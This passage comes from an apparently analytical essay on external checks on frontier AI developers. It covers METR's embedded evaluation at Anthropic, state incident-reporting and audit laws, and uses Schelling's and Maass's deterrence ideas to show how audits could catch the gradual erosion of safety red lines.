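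Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. But its work since then shows some independence. In November, it said publicly that Anthropic had probably been accelerating faster than the company's own report suggested. According to Brinsa, METR also thought that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

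The objection about authority is harder to answer, because the company still decides what to do. Embedded evaluators can investigate and publish their findings, which provides the transparency that many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues wanted. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on real decisions.

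Conflicts of interest are another drawback. The workshop's participants thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Goodfire, the fourth organisation in OpenAI's pilots, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which may be valuable but isn't the same as having an outside judge. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

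### Which arrangements can detect gradual change

State laws add some compulsory checks. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026), while California allows 15 days. A first violation of the New York law can bring a fine of up to $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company it covers. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

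The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

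| Arrangement | What it examines | Can it detect gradual change? |
|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Training, decisions and internal data | Yes, and it has done so for the pace of research |
| OpenAI's pilots | Agreed parts of training and testing, for weeks or months | Within one project, but over years only if OpenAI repeats them |
| OpenAI's safety cases | An argument at each move towards release | Only if reviewers compare it with older cases |
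| Illinois audits | A developer, once a year | Only if auditors compare one year with another |
| State incident reports | Serious events | Poorly, since a line can drift without any incident |
| Auditors under the accord | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

An audit can easily miss changes to the line itself. A company that weakens its safety framework in June and follows the new version until December will pass an audit that checks only whether it followed its framework. California's law partly addresses this by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change within 30days. But each justification covers only one change, so someone still has to assess their combined effect. An auditor could do this each year by comparing the current framework with the first one.

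METR has tried a method better suited to gradual change. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. If METR asks the same questions each time, a slow change should show up across the series even when consecutive reports differ little. METR also publishes changes to its own work. When it revised its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it released both versions with a list of the differences.

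### Responses that need no decision

An automatic response takes away the defender's choice to let a small step pass. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* compares this to an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy can no longer hope that the army will retreat and has to decide whether to attack troops who have to fight. Schelling thought that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone has noticed an option that the defender forgot to close off.

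An accident or a false alarm can also trigger an automatic response, and the threat of one may not be believable. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". Schelling doubted that the United States should rely on a ritual like that. He preferred threats in proportion to the offence, and gave the example of tanks sent to control a riot. Their crews can't credibly threaten to machine-gun everyone who touches the tanks, so they use a bumper that gives a mild electric shock.

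Some AI rules have a mild automatic effect of this kind. The European duties begin when a model passes the compute threshold, even if no one has decided that it is dangerous. OpenAI's system for halting training jobs is fast, but someone still has to give the order.

Anthropic's original promise to pause was closer to a binding commitment, but the company could undo it by publishing a new policy, and eventually did. A developer could bind itself more firmly by signing a contract to forfeit a large sum if it trains past a line without an outside evaluator's agreement. No leading developer appears to have done this.

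### Responding unpredictably

Schelling also suggested that a defender that can't define its commitments exactly could acquire a reputation for "sometimes, unpredictably, reacting where it need not". An intruder then can't count on being safe just below the threshold. He wrote that if a country can't set reliable tripwires everywhere, "an occasional booby trap placed at random" may serve much the same purpose over time.

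A regulator could hardly use this remedy as Schelling described it, because courts expect agencies to give reasons and to treat similar cases alike. A company that lost its licence for exceeding a limit by 4 per cent, after a rival had exceeded it by 6 per cent without penalty, would appeal and probably win. Schelling thought that even governments dealing with one another couldn't do this for long, because a government that must look responsible can't keep looking impulsive about its most important decisions. Between nuclear powers, a random overreaction could also start the war it was meant to prevent.

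But a regulator can lawfully be unpredictable about where it looks, as tax authorities are when they choose some returns at random. Suppose it examines one model update in ten, and a developer splits a large change into 20 small ones. The chance that it examines at least one of them is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

Splitting a change into smaller steps would then make inspection more likely, reversing the usual advantage of small steps. This works only if inspectors measure the total change since a fixed starting point. If they look at only a single update, they will find a small step and approve it. Current AI arrangements mostly use agreed scopes and fixed dates, although the workshop's participants raised the idea of assigning evaluators to companies at random to reduce conflicts of interest.

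### Leaving the decision to escalate with the other side

Maass's main advice in *Salami Tactics* is to force the aggressor to make the dangerous decision that a fait accompli would otherwise leave to the defender.

His model shows what it takes to deter an aggressor that fully expects a response. As before, i is the gain from this step and v the probability that a response reverses it. Let y be the further gains the aggressor hopes for, c the cost of the step and u the punishment. The aggressor still goes ahead whenever

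(1 − v) × (i + y) > c + u.

Suppose the step is worth 5 to the aggressor and later steps are worth 15. If a response succeeds half the time, the aggressor expects to keep 10, so its expected losses, including punishment, must exceed 10 to deter it. If a response succeeds nine times in ten, the aggressor expects to keep only 2, and a much lighter penalty is enough. This is why Maass puts more weight on making gains difficult to take and keep than on threatening later retaliation. He prefers troops who can slow an invasion to a token force whose deaths would supposedly bring in the rest of the alliance, because the token force still relies on the alliance's will to act afterwards. He also advises defenders to prepare a range of milder penalties, since a threat of war over a minor interest is hard to believe.

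The nearest equivalent for AI is to require permission before a release, as the MONITOR Act would if Congress passed it. A developer that won't wait then has to make the escalating move itself, by openly breaking the law. Keeping model weights private until a review is complete would also raise v, since the company could still withdraw the model.

Maass admits that his advice has a weakness, because aggressors choose targets that the defender doesn't value much and may not want to spend resources protecting. A licensing office needs staff who understand the most advanced models, and every application takes time, even when the model is harmless.

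### Reviewing the line without eroding it

Rigid lines can block harmless progress, so Karnofsky proposes drawing few of them. He reserves tripwires for abilities that have a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, and that companies can't make safe quickly and cheaply. He leaves out fraud, for example, because banks could probably improve their defences before the losses became enormous.

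Even a short list will contain mistakes, so governments and companies need a way to correct them. The workshop's participants generally thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the failure of an important assumption, should trigger updates to a risk model. If experts updated the model only on a fixed schedule, they might react too slowly in a busy year and waste effort in a quiet one.

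But a developer most wants to move a red line when a much more capable model arrives, and a change made then is hard to distinguish from erosion. One way to combine the two approaches is to let developers tighten a limit in response to new evidence at any time but loosen it only at a scheduled review, with the agreement of someone who doesn't profit from the release. If reviews were held every six months, a harmless model that fell on the wrong side of the line would wait three months on average. That is a real drawback, though Anthropic recently accepted a delay half as long without a rule requiring it.

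Jackson and colleagues also recommend keeping a list of the assumptions behind each estimate, with the evidence for each one and how confident the experts are in it. Reviewers of a red line could use the same kind of list. Someone who wanted to raise a limit would have to name the assumption that had failed and show what had changed since the experts wrote it down, so an approaching launch date would not count as a reason.
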